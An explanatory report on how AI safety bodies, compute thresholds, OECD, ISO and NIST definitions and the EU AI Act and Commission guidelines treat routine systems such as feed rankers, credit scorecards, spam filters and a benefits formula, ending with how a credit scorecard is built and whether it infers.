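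The 2026 edition also concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. It says the scope was narrowed after extensive consultation, because scientists understand the emerging risks least and because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the wider effects of AI.

Governments have made similar choices for their AI institutes. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it told the institute to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity and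 weapons. Neither body has much reason under its remit to examine an ordinary feed ranker or credit score.

### Compute thresholds in state laws

California and New York laws on the most advanced AI models exclude routine systems even more clearly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold, which had appeared earlier in a federal executive order.

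Routine systems fall far below the threshold. Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression with 12 inputs to the records of 10 million borrowers, going through the data 100 times and using about four operations per input each time. That takes 12 × 10⁷ × 100 × 4, or about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations. The threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times higher. A feed ranker needs far more computing power. A common rule of thumb for transformers is that training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of data, so a ranker with a billion weights and a trillion recorded actions would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is still less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

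A larger feed ranker would still fall outside California's SB 53, which covers only foundation models. These are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Even if a feed did more harm than that in total, the harm would be spread over millions of people and many years rather than caused by a single incident.

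A compute threshold makes sense for a law of this kind because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it does not measure how many people a system affects, or how badly.

### Is the focus on advanced general systems justified?

The best argument for giving everyday systems less attention in alignment research is that the worst outcomes from more capable AI are much worse. Bengio et al. would be wrong to give a feed that shows slightly angrier posts the same weight as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon.

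 The measured effects of feeds are small so far, while no experiment can safely measure a catastrophe in advance.

Another argument for focusing on other problems is that these systems already get attention from other fields. Social scientists study feeds, as in the experiment on X by economists and political scientists. Regulators supervise lenders, and EU platform law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their feeds. An extra researcher may therefore achieve more on a problem that few others are working on.

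Critics reply that work on speculative catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". It is only partly convincing, because a biological weapons expert at a security institute would probably not otherwise study credit scores.

The case for leaving routine systems to other fields is strong for scorecards and spam filters, but weaker for feed rankers trained to maximise long-term engagement. Social scientists can measure whether a feed changes people's opinions, but that doesn't answer the question alignment researchers raised, which is whether the ranker's training rewards such changes. Answering it requires knowing how the company trains and selects its rankers. Experiments lasting weeks or months may also miss slow effects, such as writers learning to produce whatever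 ranks highly.

### A lost label or a deliberate choice?

The AI effect doesn't explain why safety institutions leave out feeds. Stray and his co-authors called recommenders "AI systems" in 2021, and Epstein and colleagues still applied the terms of alignment research to X's feed in 2026. Some contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* also know the subject well. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser, and Micah Carroll, an informal reviewer, co-wrote the paper on preference shifts.

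The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which are problems for the newest chatbots as well as for older systems, so this too was a choice between risks, not a rejection of technology that had become familiar. The British and American governments likewise announced their institutes' priorities openly.

The reason is less clear for credit scorecards. A focus on general-purpose AI excludes them, so nobody had to decide whether they were AI. Safety researchers may have judged them a low priority or never thought of them as part of their field.

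## How do the OECD, ISO and NIST define AI?

The best-known official definitions of AI are broad enough to cover routine machine learning. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries; from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that jointly write technical standards; and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. All three cover the feed ranker, both credit models and the spam filter, and none clearly excludes even the benefits formula. But nobody has to apply these definitions, and an organisation that does largely decides which of its systems to include.

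### The OECD definition and its 2023 revision

OECD countries adopted their first definition of AI in 2019, as part of a set of principles, and approved a new version in November 2023.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A "machine-based system" | The same |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| How it works | Not mentioned | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
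| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What it influences | "Real or virtual environments" | "Physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems vary | In autonomy | In autonomy, and in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

In a post on its website, the OECD explained each change. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. "Adaptiveness" describes systems that keep changing after release, and one of the OECD's examples is a recommender that adapts to each user's preferences. The OECD also hoped to align its wording with the rules that the EU and Japan were working on.

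For routine systems, the most important new word is "infers". In the OECD's post, a system infers when it computes an output by passing an input through one or more models. The post's example is a neural network that recognises objects, which it describes as an algebraic expression of additions, multiplications and certain nonlinear operations. A narrower reading, in which inferring how to generate outputs means learning, would exclude the benefits formula because a programmer told the computer exactly what to do.

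A logistic-regression scorecard fits that description too:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ weight × fact))

Here b is a constant, and the model applies one nonlinear function to the weighted sum. The benefits formula has the same ingredients. For anyone earning up to €1,200 a month, it is:

payment = 500 − 0.5 × max(0, earnings − 200)

The "max" turns negative numbers into zero, so people who earn less than €200 lose nothing. Many neural networks use the same operation between their layers. The difference between the formula and the network is that people chose the formula's numbers, but the post's explanation of "infers" doesn't mention where the numbers come from.

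The OECD also accepts that people can build AI models by hand. A 2019 OECD paper, quoted by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, allows a model to rest on "data and/or expert knowledge". The OECD (2024) counts neural networks, statistical models and decision trees as AI models in its explanatory memorandum on the new definition, whether programmers build them by hand or derive them from data. It adds that "infer" can also refer to the earlier stage at which developers derive a model from data. The OECD says the definition covers systems from simple to complex, and suggests that governments may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular use.

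The definition is therefore broad on purpose, and the scorecard's simplicity does not exclude it. Hand-written rules can count as well. The OECD does not say whether every calculation that follows written rules involves a "model", but if every such calculation does, the definition covers most business software.

### ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the main international standard on AI vocabulary. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. Taken literally, the definition includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales by adding 2% to this year's.

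According to a note to the definition, an AI system "can use" techniques related to artificial intelligence to develop a model. This doesn't narrow the definition, because the techniques are optional. Excluding a spreadsheet because it uses no AI techniques would also be circular, since the standard defines artificial intelligence as the research and development of AI systems.

The standard defines inference separately, as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". A premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. ISO and IEC took this definition from an older computing vocabulary and added the last three kinds of premise, which suit machine learning better than facts and rules do. The benefits formula meets the definition. One premise is the fact that someone earned €600, another is the rule that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each euro earned above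 €200, and the conclusion is a payment of €300. But this doesn't settle whether the formula is AI, because ISO's definition of an AI system doesn't mention inference.

Other entries in the standard show that hand-written rules can be AI. They include "symbolic AI", which applies explicitly defined rules, and "expert systems", which use knowledge supplied by human experts to solve problems. A program that encodes a doctor's judgment about which symptoms suggest which disease would be an expert system. The benefits formula fits this definition less well, because the officials who chose €500 were setting a policy rather than passing on what they knew. A larger program that works out which of several hundred pages of welfare rules apply to a claimant would look much more like an expert system, but the standard gives no criterion for separating it from the formula.

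ISO and IEC define autonomy unusually strictly, calling a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention or oversight. None of the five example systems can do this. This doesn't stop a system from counting as AI, though, because ISO and IEC expect AI systems only to have varying levels of automation, which means running without a person's help under specified conditions. A lender therefore couldn't use its scorecard's lack of autonomy to argue that the scorecard isn't AI.

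A draft amendment to the standard, ISO/IEC's *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025), adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". It also adds a short passage describing AI alignment as making the use and outcomes of AI match human values and expectations. It does not change the definitions of an AI system or of inference. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025, and European standards bodies plan to publish their version in March 2027. ISO and IEC registered a second amendment as a project in October 2025, without giving its subject.

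### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for companies and public bodies. It adapts its definition of AI from the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989. The definition covers any "engineered or machine-based system" that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

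Like ISO's definition, this one is broader than the OECD's current text in that it doesn't require a system to infer anything, because NIST published it ten months before the OECD's revision. The benefits formula runs on a machine, has an objective and produces decisions that affect people's incomes, so on a literal reading it is AI. NIST probably didn't intend this, since the framework repeatedly contrasts AI with "traditional software". The framework lists ways in which their risks differ, such as training data that changes over time, but these are typical features of AI rather than a test for it.

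The framework is clearer about machine learning. In it, NIST asks organisations to record what kind of task each AI system performs, with classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples. A spam filter is a classifier and a feed ranker is a recommender. NIST also suggests that systems may deserve higher priority at first if they are trained on personal data or their outputs affect people, and credit models meet both conditions.

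NIST is revising the framework. According to the updated online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The definition of AI was not on that list, and the online edition still has the 2023 wording. NIST's additions so far have concerned particular technologies and uses, with a guide to generative AI published in 2024 and one on critical infrastructure proposed in April 2026.

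### The five systems under each definition

| Example system | OECD (2023) | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | Yes, and the OECD gives recommenders as an example | Yes, with ranking listed as a typical task | Yes, with recommenders listed |
| Logistic-regression scorecard | Yes, if a computer does the sums | Yes | Yes |
| Boosted-tree credit model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
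| Trained spam filter | Yes | Yes, with classification listed as a typical task | Yes, with classifiers listed |
| Benefits formula | Unclear | Yes if read literally, but probably not intended | Yes if read literally, but probably not intended |

None of the definitions sets a minimum level of complexity or excludes a technique because it is old. They also treat the two credit models alike. A paper scorecard that a loan officer adds up by hand might fall outside the OECD's definition because no machine is involved, even though the applicant would get the same score.

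The definitions are also unclear about where one system ends and another begins. A credit bureau such as SCHUFA calculates a score, and a lender compares it with a cut-off. This could be one AI system run by two companies, or an AI system whose output the lender feeds into an ordinary rule. Someone trying to find out who is responsible for a refused loan would want to know which.

Sun and colleagues propose calling the trained weights and their arrangement the model, and the model plus everything needed to use it, including the interface for inputs and outputs, the system. Under these definitions, a scorecard's points would be the model, and the software that looks up an applicant's records and adds up the points would be part of the system. But the researchers wrote their working definitions for neural networks, so applying them to a scorecard is a stretch. The definitions also leave unclear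 whether the bureau's system includes a cut-off that another company chose.

### How the definitions affect the law

None of these three definitions has legal force by itself. The OECD's appears in a recommendation to governments, and ISO and IEC standards and NIST's framework are voluntary. They matter legally because lawmakers copy them. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most definitions in standards and regulations derive from the OECD's. Standards bodies in countries including Japan, Australia, Brazil and India have also adopted ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged.

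In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD writes that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and a Council of Europe treaty all adopt its definition, refer to it or "only slightly deviate" from it. But slight differences can decide whether a law covers a system. For example, the EU's version includes the word "infers", which the European Commission reads as excluding software that only follows rules written by people. NIST's version lacks that word, so the benefits formula could be AI under NIST's definition but not under the EU's.

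A standard can also have legal effect when a law gives companies a benefit for following it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" (one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. These standards describe how to comply with the Act but can't change which systems it covers, because the Act has its own definition of AI.

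Progress on these standards has been slow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, which are systems in uses that the Act treats as carrying serious risk. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

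The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check and document its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and the standard gained harmonised status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development that month. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

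### Who decides which systems to include

Companies can also pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Like ISO standards for information security and other subjects, it requires an organisation to set the boundaries of its own "AI management system". A bank could include its customer service chatbot and leave out the scorecard that helps decide who gets a loan. Its certificate would be genuine and would state its scope, but a customer who read only that the bank was certified might assume that the certificate covered lending.

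NIST's framework leaves organisations similar room for choice. It recommends that they keep an inventory of their AI systems and base the resources they give it on their own risk priorities. They can also choose which parts of the framework to follow, and NIST doesn't tell them how much risk to accept.

This flexibility is reasonable because a small company can't review every program it uses, and a large one may want to start with a single department. Organisations also have to be selective because the definitions are so broad. One that took NIST's wording literally might have to list its payroll spreadsheets. But neither document gives a rule for deciding which systems are too simple or ordinary to include, so staff are likely to rely on their own idea of what AI is.

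Everyday ideas about AI could affect which systems an organisation lists in its AI inventory. The city employees who didn't class licence plate readers as AI would probably leave them out, even though all three definitions cover them. Nobody knows how often organisations leave out older systems, partly because neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to publish their inventories.

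An organisation could reduce the problem by asking its staff which programs were fitted to data, instead of which ones use AI. Their answers would include scorecards and spam filters, whatever people call them, but not the benefits formula. To find every program that could cause someone to lose their income, the organisation would also have to ask what each one decides.

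## What does the EU AI Act count as an AI system?

The AI Act's definition covers most software that learns from data and excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The feed ranker, the boosted-tree credit model and the spam filter therefore meet the definition, but the benefits formula doesn't. Simple and long-established methods are harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some software that does learn from data, partly for reasons that don't appear in the Act.

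### The list in the 2021 proposal

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people set, and that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list had three groups: machine learning; "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list without the full process for changing a law.

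This clearly covered the feed ranker, the spam filter and both credit models (the scorecard and the boosted trees), because all of them learn from data. It covered the benefits formula only if a short hand-written rule counts as a "logic-based approach".

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, and many of them thought the definition was far too broad. Their comments from autumn 2021 appear in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). Austria wrote that the list would turn almost any modern software into AI. Belgium noted that randomised controlled trials in medicine use statistical approaches, though few people would call such trials AI. Slovakia doubted that any true AI system used only the third group of techniques, and asked for an example. Portugal found the definition circular, because it defined AI by a list of AI techniques that covered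 practically every way of computing something.

Governments gave different reasons for leaving statistical methods out. Denmark objected to covering systems that "have been around for decades and should not be considered as AI", and added that the definition ignored autonomy. Czechia wanted to exclude regression because it thought such methods less risky than complex, autonomous systems. Poland considered statistical techniques part of data science rather than AI, and Estonia wanted to keep only the more complicated kinds of machine learning. These reasons lead to different definitions. For example, a neural network that a bank had used since the 1990s would count as AI under Estonia's criterion but not under one based on age.

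Sweden said the definition was so broad that every IT system used for recruitment would become high-risk AI. Denmark feared that most of the AI systems its public sector already used to assess benefits would also become high-risk, and asked for software that automates codified rules to be explicitly excluded. Ireland, in a companion volume of *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), warned that the rules could burden ordinary automated processes and hold back innovation. Portugal disliked the definition but wanted the Act's transparency rules to cover automatic decisions about matters such as credit and social benefits.

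### How the definition narrowed

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in late 2021, produced the first redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The redraft requires an AI system to work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The change was partly meant to exclude traditional software that is "normally not considered as artificial intelligence". If that phrase refers to ordinary usage, it is an unreliable basis for a legal boundary, since only about half of Americans in Pew's 2022 quiz identified the spam filter as AI.

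A year later the governments agreed on a common position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It deleted Annex I and the Commission's power to amend it, and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also stated that a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" is not AI, as Denmark had asked. BusinessEurope (2022), a lobby group for European companies, welcomed the Council's decisions on the definition.

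Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) described the new definition as only "slightly narrower". Annex I's third group was no longer a separate entry, but a new recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law) listed most of it under machine learning, including Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The recital also named logistic regression. Czechia, which had asked in 2021 for regression to be left out, was chairing the negotiations by then and wrote the final compromise.

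The European Parliament's position of June 2023 followed the OECD's wording more closely, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). It described an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with varying autonomy and generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. This wording did not require the system to infer anything, and only a recital distinguished AI from simpler software. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reports that left-of-centre members had pushed for a broader definition, while conservative groups preferred a narrower one.

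The final text combines the two positions. Article 3(1) uses the OECD-style wording that the Parliament wanted. It also requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, as the Council's version did in slightly different words. Recital 12 keeps the Council's exclusion of systems based on rules that only people define, but it no longer mentions logistic regression and describes machine learning only as approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives". The negotiators may have wanted to exclude regression from the definition, or they may have thought the general description already covered it.

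### Why inference does most of the work

The European Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. The benefits formula fails only one of them.

| Element of the definition | The benefits formula |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on a computer |
| Designed for some level of autonomy | Works out the payment by itself once a clerk enters the earnings |
| May adapt after deployment | Never adapts, but this element is optional |
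| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Calculates the payment that the policy sets |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Does not, because people wrote every rule |
| Generates outputs such as predictions or decisions | Decides an amount |
| Outputs can influence an environment | Changes what the office pays |

Payroll software and tax calculators would get the same results. The inference element is meant to test where a system's rules came from, and the Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition". It also writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand". Someone could argue that the formula lacks autonomy, since the Commission looks for outputs that a person has not "explicitly and exactly specified", and the officials who wrote the formula did in a sense specify every payment. But autonomy would then also depend on where the rules came from.

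Recital 12 uses "inference" in two senses. One is obtaining outputs, which every program does. The other is the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, which systems use mainly while developers are building them. The Commission writes that the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" means more than deriving outputs from given inputs and refers to this building phase. A spam filter whose weights never change after release therefore still counts as an AI system, because a fitting procedure set those weights.

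Under Recital 12, logic- and knowledge-based approaches qualify as well as machine learning. This creates a difficulty, because people write the rules in an expert system too. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report points out that the recital seems to exclude human-made rules in one sentence and include them in another.

The Council's 2022 text suggests a way to reconcile the two. It describes such systems as having a knowledge base, which experts usually fill with facts and rules, and a separate inference engine that combines them to extract new information. For example, a program could combine hundreds of medical rules to diagnose a set of symptoms that no expert had considered. The benefits formula only calculates a payment from earnings. But a program that searches a large body of welfare law for the rules that apply to a claimant might well have an inference engine, and so could be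 an AI system even if it learned nothing from data.

The guidelines don't make clear where that line falls. They list early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a "prominent example" of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

### The systems that clearly count

A trained spam filter is the first example of machine learning in the European Commission's guidelines. Other examples include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, software that classifies images, and medical devices trained on scans labelled by experts. The Commission also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as a way to personalise recommendations.

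| Example system | 2021 proposal | Article 3(1), as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | AI | AI |
| Boosted-tree credit model | AI | AI |
| Trained spam filter | AI | AI |
| Benefits formula | Arguable | Not AI |

For these four systems, three years of negotiation settled the status of the benefits formula and changed nothing else.

The feed ranker qualifies even though X sets the weights in its scoring formula, because a neural network makes the predictions and the rules are therefore not defined "solely" by people. The Commission treats sorting and filtering a database by fixed criteria as ordinary data processing, so a feed that only sorts posts by date would not qualify, even on the same platform.

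The guidelines do not mention credit scoring, but the boosted-tree model learns from past cases with known outcomes, like the fraud detection system they use as an example. Their exclusions do not mention boosted trees.

The benefits formula falls outside the Act's definition. If officials trained a model on past fraud cases and used it to choose which claims to inspect, that model would be an AI system, but the software calculating the payments still would not be.

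### What the guidelines exclude

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition, although some of them can "infer in a narrow manner". Its reason is that they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. The point about adjusting output is odd, because the Commission says elsewhere in the guidelines that a system does not need to adapt after release to be AI.

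**Optimisation (paragraphs 42–45).** Optimisation means searching for the values that give the best result, such as the cheapest delivery route. The Commission excludes systems that improve this kind of calculation or that speed up and approximate well-established methods, and it gives linear and logistic regression as examples. It also describes a system that uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds or turbulence so that a physics-based weather forecast runs faster, and another that uses it to predict network traffic so that a satellite can share out power and bandwidth.

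In the weather example, the learned model replaces a slow part of a calculation that scientists already knew how to do. It is reasonable to treat such a model differently from one that decides something about a person. But optimisation alone can't justify exclusion, because training almost any machine learning model means searching for the best weights. The guidelines mention optimising a "cost function", a measure of error, as a typical objective of an AI system.

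**Basic data processing** (paragraphs 46–47) covers software that follows fixed instructions from people, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month, a standard spreadsheet, and a program that calculates a survey average. The Commission also includes software that only describes data or tests hypotheses, such as a dashboard that shows sales by region but doesn't recommend what to sell. The benefits formula belongs in this group. Of the exclusions, this one has the clearest basis in recital 12.

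**Classical heuristics (paragraph 48).** A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good answer when finding the best one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. It looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. If people wrote the formula, the program does not learn from data.

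Excluding this program is surprising, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, probably the most famous AI system of the 1990s, also relied mainly on search. Minimax is a search method, so the exclusion also fits badly with the Commission's own list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count, which includes "search and optimisation methods".

**Simple prediction (paragraphs 49–51).** The last exclusion covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. The examples all use averages, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, or using the average of past cases to estimate how long a customer complaint will take to resolve. Developers often use these predictions as a baseline to check whether a more complicated model is worth using.

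Nobody is likely to object to excluding these averages from a law on AI, but the wording is a problem because it depends on how well a system performs rather than how it works. Read literally, it means a neural network would stop being AI if it predicted no better than an average. A company could then escape the Act because its product performed badly, and the same product could count as AI in one shop but not in another with less predictable customers.

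Paragraph 49 also doesn't specify how to measure performance. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. A program that approves every payment makes 100 mistakes, so it is 99.9% accurate. A trained fraud detector that misses 40 frauds and wrongly flags 60 honest payments also makes 100 mistakes, so it is no more accurate, even though it catches 60 frauds and the program catches none. Since the Commission lists fraud detection as AI, it presumably did not intend paragraph 49 to exclude such a detector. The paragraph is best read as covering only systems that are simple averages or close to them.

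### "For many years"

Under paragraph 42 of the guidelines, a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" could indicate that it does not go beyond basic data processing. This is the closest the guidelines come to making the AI effect official policy. Neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 mentions a system's age.

The European Commission doesn't explain what "consolidated" means or how many years are enough. It is also unclear whether the product's age or the technique's age counts. A lender might have written its program last month using a method from the 1950s, or installed a neural network twenty years ago and never changed it. If the product's age counts, unchanged software could fall outside the definition once it has been in use long enough. If the technique's age counts, more of today's machine learning will become eligible for exclusion over time.

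How long a system has been in use can't be decisive, though, because trained spam filters have been around for decades and are still the Commission's standard example of AI. The sentence is also hedged with the words "indication" and "could be", so a regulator could follow the guidelines and still give a system's age very little weight.

As a possible justification, Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. Long use might then be rough evidence that the risks are known. This is less convincing because the Act already deals with age separately. According to a footnote in the same source, systems in use before a cut-off date benefit from grandfathering, an exemption from new rules, so the definition didn't need to account for age too.

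The sentence does not clearly show that officials stopped calling something AI because it became routine. Denmark made a similar argument in 2021 based on the age of some statistical systems, but it apparently thought those systems should never have been called AI. The practical effect could still be the same, because a company would have a reason to argue that its software is too familiar to be AI.

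### Are the exclusions legally sound?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, published its objections in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the day after the guidelines came out. ICCL argues that the guidelines exclude regression only when it is part of improving an optimisation method. On this reading, the Act still covers a model that uses logistic regression to help decide who gets public benefits.

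ICCL's second objection is that paragraph 42 contradicts the Act. According to recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL takes this to mean any one of the three is enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but says they don't transcend basic data processing. ICCL also calls the "many years" criterion "bizarre" and objects to using performance as a reason to exclude machine learning.

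The contradiction also exists within the guidelines. Paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage. A regression model learns its weights from data when it is built, so it can't be basic data processing in that sense. The Commission could reply that recital 12 separately calls for a distinction between AI and "simpler traditional software systems", and that the guidelines are meant to define "simpler". That is probably its best defence, but the recital presents the ability to infer as what distinguishes AI, and the Commission has already conceded that these models have that ability.

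The case for excluding conventional software in general is stronger. Without some limit, the Act would treat a tax calculator like a trained model, and companies would have to check nearly every program they own. Regulators also couldn't use the definition to decide which systems to examine. The exclusion of rules written solely by people avoids most of these problems, and it doesn't depend on the guidelines because it is in the Act itself.

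Going further and excluding software that learns is harder to justify. A shop that predicts sales from an average would lose little if its spreadsheet counted as AI, because most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The definition matters most in sensitive uses such as recruitment, benefits and credit, where leaving a system out can remove protections from the people it is used to assess. Governments worried about the burden in those areas could have asked for a shorter list of sensitive uses instead of a narrower definition, and several asked for both.

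### Who has the final word

The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025, as C(2025) 924, and issued the final version on 29 July, as C(2025) 5053. Both texts have the same 64 paragraphs, and the sentence about "many years" and its footnote, which ICCL had criticised, are unchanged. The Commission says it will update the guidelines as practical experience and new cases come in (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025).

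The guidelines do not bind courts or the national authorities that enforce the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the "many years" criterion, or any other part of the guidelines, if it finds that the Act does not support it.

A company that wrongly relies on one of the exclusions therefore risks a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems and 7% for using AI in a way the Act prohibits. Data Protection Report advises companies to set aside tools that are obviously not AI, such as word processors, and then to ask what each remaining tool is used for before asking whether it is AI. If the use is prohibited, the definition is hardly worth arguing about, according to the report, because the same practice is likely to cause problems under other laws.

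## Is a credit scorecard an AI system under the EU Act?

A credit scorecard is probably an AI system under the EU Act if software worked out part of its structure from data. If people chose the structure and software only fitted the weights, the answer is unclear, and lenders, supervisors and departments of the European Commission have disagreed. Two scorecards that give applicants nearly the same scores could therefore have different legal statuses because of how they were made.

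In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS looked for the dividing line in the most detail. They sorted systems into levels by how strongly data influence the way they turn inputs into outputs, then built two scorecards to see which level each would reach.

### Five levels of inference

| Level | What the data decide | Example |
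|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people write every rule | The benefits formula |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression on inputs that people chose |
| 2 | Which of several options, listed in advance, the model uses | Regression for which software picks the inputs |
| 3 | The structure of the model | A decision tree |
| 4 | The features the model works with | A neural network |

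At Level 1, a developer might choose the formula ax² + bx + c and use data to estimate a, b and c. The formula keeps that form however much data there is. At Level 2, the developer lists possible inputs, and software adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the model most, until the gains become too small.

At Level 3, nobody lists the options. In a decision tree, for example, the data determine the number of questions, their order and their cut-offs. Decision trees belong to Level 3a because people can read the resulting rules. Level 3b covers methods that never produce explicit rules, such as judging a new borrower by the most similar past borrowers.

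The boosted-tree credit model reaches Level 3a and the neural feed ranker Level 4. A spam filter could be as low as Level 1, since a simple one gives each word a weight and adds them up. A legal definition that starts above Level 1 could therefore exclude some trained spam filters, even though the trained spam filter is the Commission's standard example of AI.

The framework doesn't set a level at which the Act begins to apply. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that systems at Level 0 are not AI, that those at Levels 3 and 4 can infer in the Act's sense, and that Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. They leave out expert systems and other logic-based approaches, which can count as AI under the Act without learning from data.

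### How to build a scorecard

The researchers used a public data set of 150,000 borrowers, with ten facts about each and a record of whether they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. They dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. They built the scorecards on 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing.

The first step is binning, which means dividing each fact into ranges. Each bin then gets a number called its weight of evidence:

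weight of evidence = ln(share of all non-defaulters in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

In one of the study's starting tables, the lowest income bin covers people earning up to 2,692 a month. It contains 12,811 of the 97,982 non-defaulters, or 13.08%, and 1,236 of the 7,018 defaulters, or 17.61%. Its weight of evidence is ln(0.1308 / 0.1761), or about −0.30, which is negative because defaulters are overrepresented in the bin. The highest income bin gets +0.45. People whose income is missing from the data get +0.21, because they defaulted less often than average.

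Developers usually want these numbers to move in one direction as income rises, so that nobody loses points for earning more. But in the starting table, the second-lowest income bin had a weight of evidence of −0.34, slightly worse than the lowest bin's. In the manual scorecard, the researchers fixed this by resetting the upper limits of the two lowest bins to 3,000 and 5,000. They also required each bin to hold at least 5% of borrowers and to include both defaulters and non-defaulters. Without the second condition, the formula could require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.

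The next step is logistic regression, this time with weights of evidence as the inputs and the probability of repaying as the output:

probability of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w × weight of evidence))

Here b is a constant and w is the fitted weight for each fact. If income were the only fact, its w would be about 1. With several facts, the weights are usually smaller because the facts overlap. For example, people with low incomes may also miss more payments, so giving both facts full weight would count the same risk twice. The points in the manual scorecard correspond to a w of about 0.35 for income.

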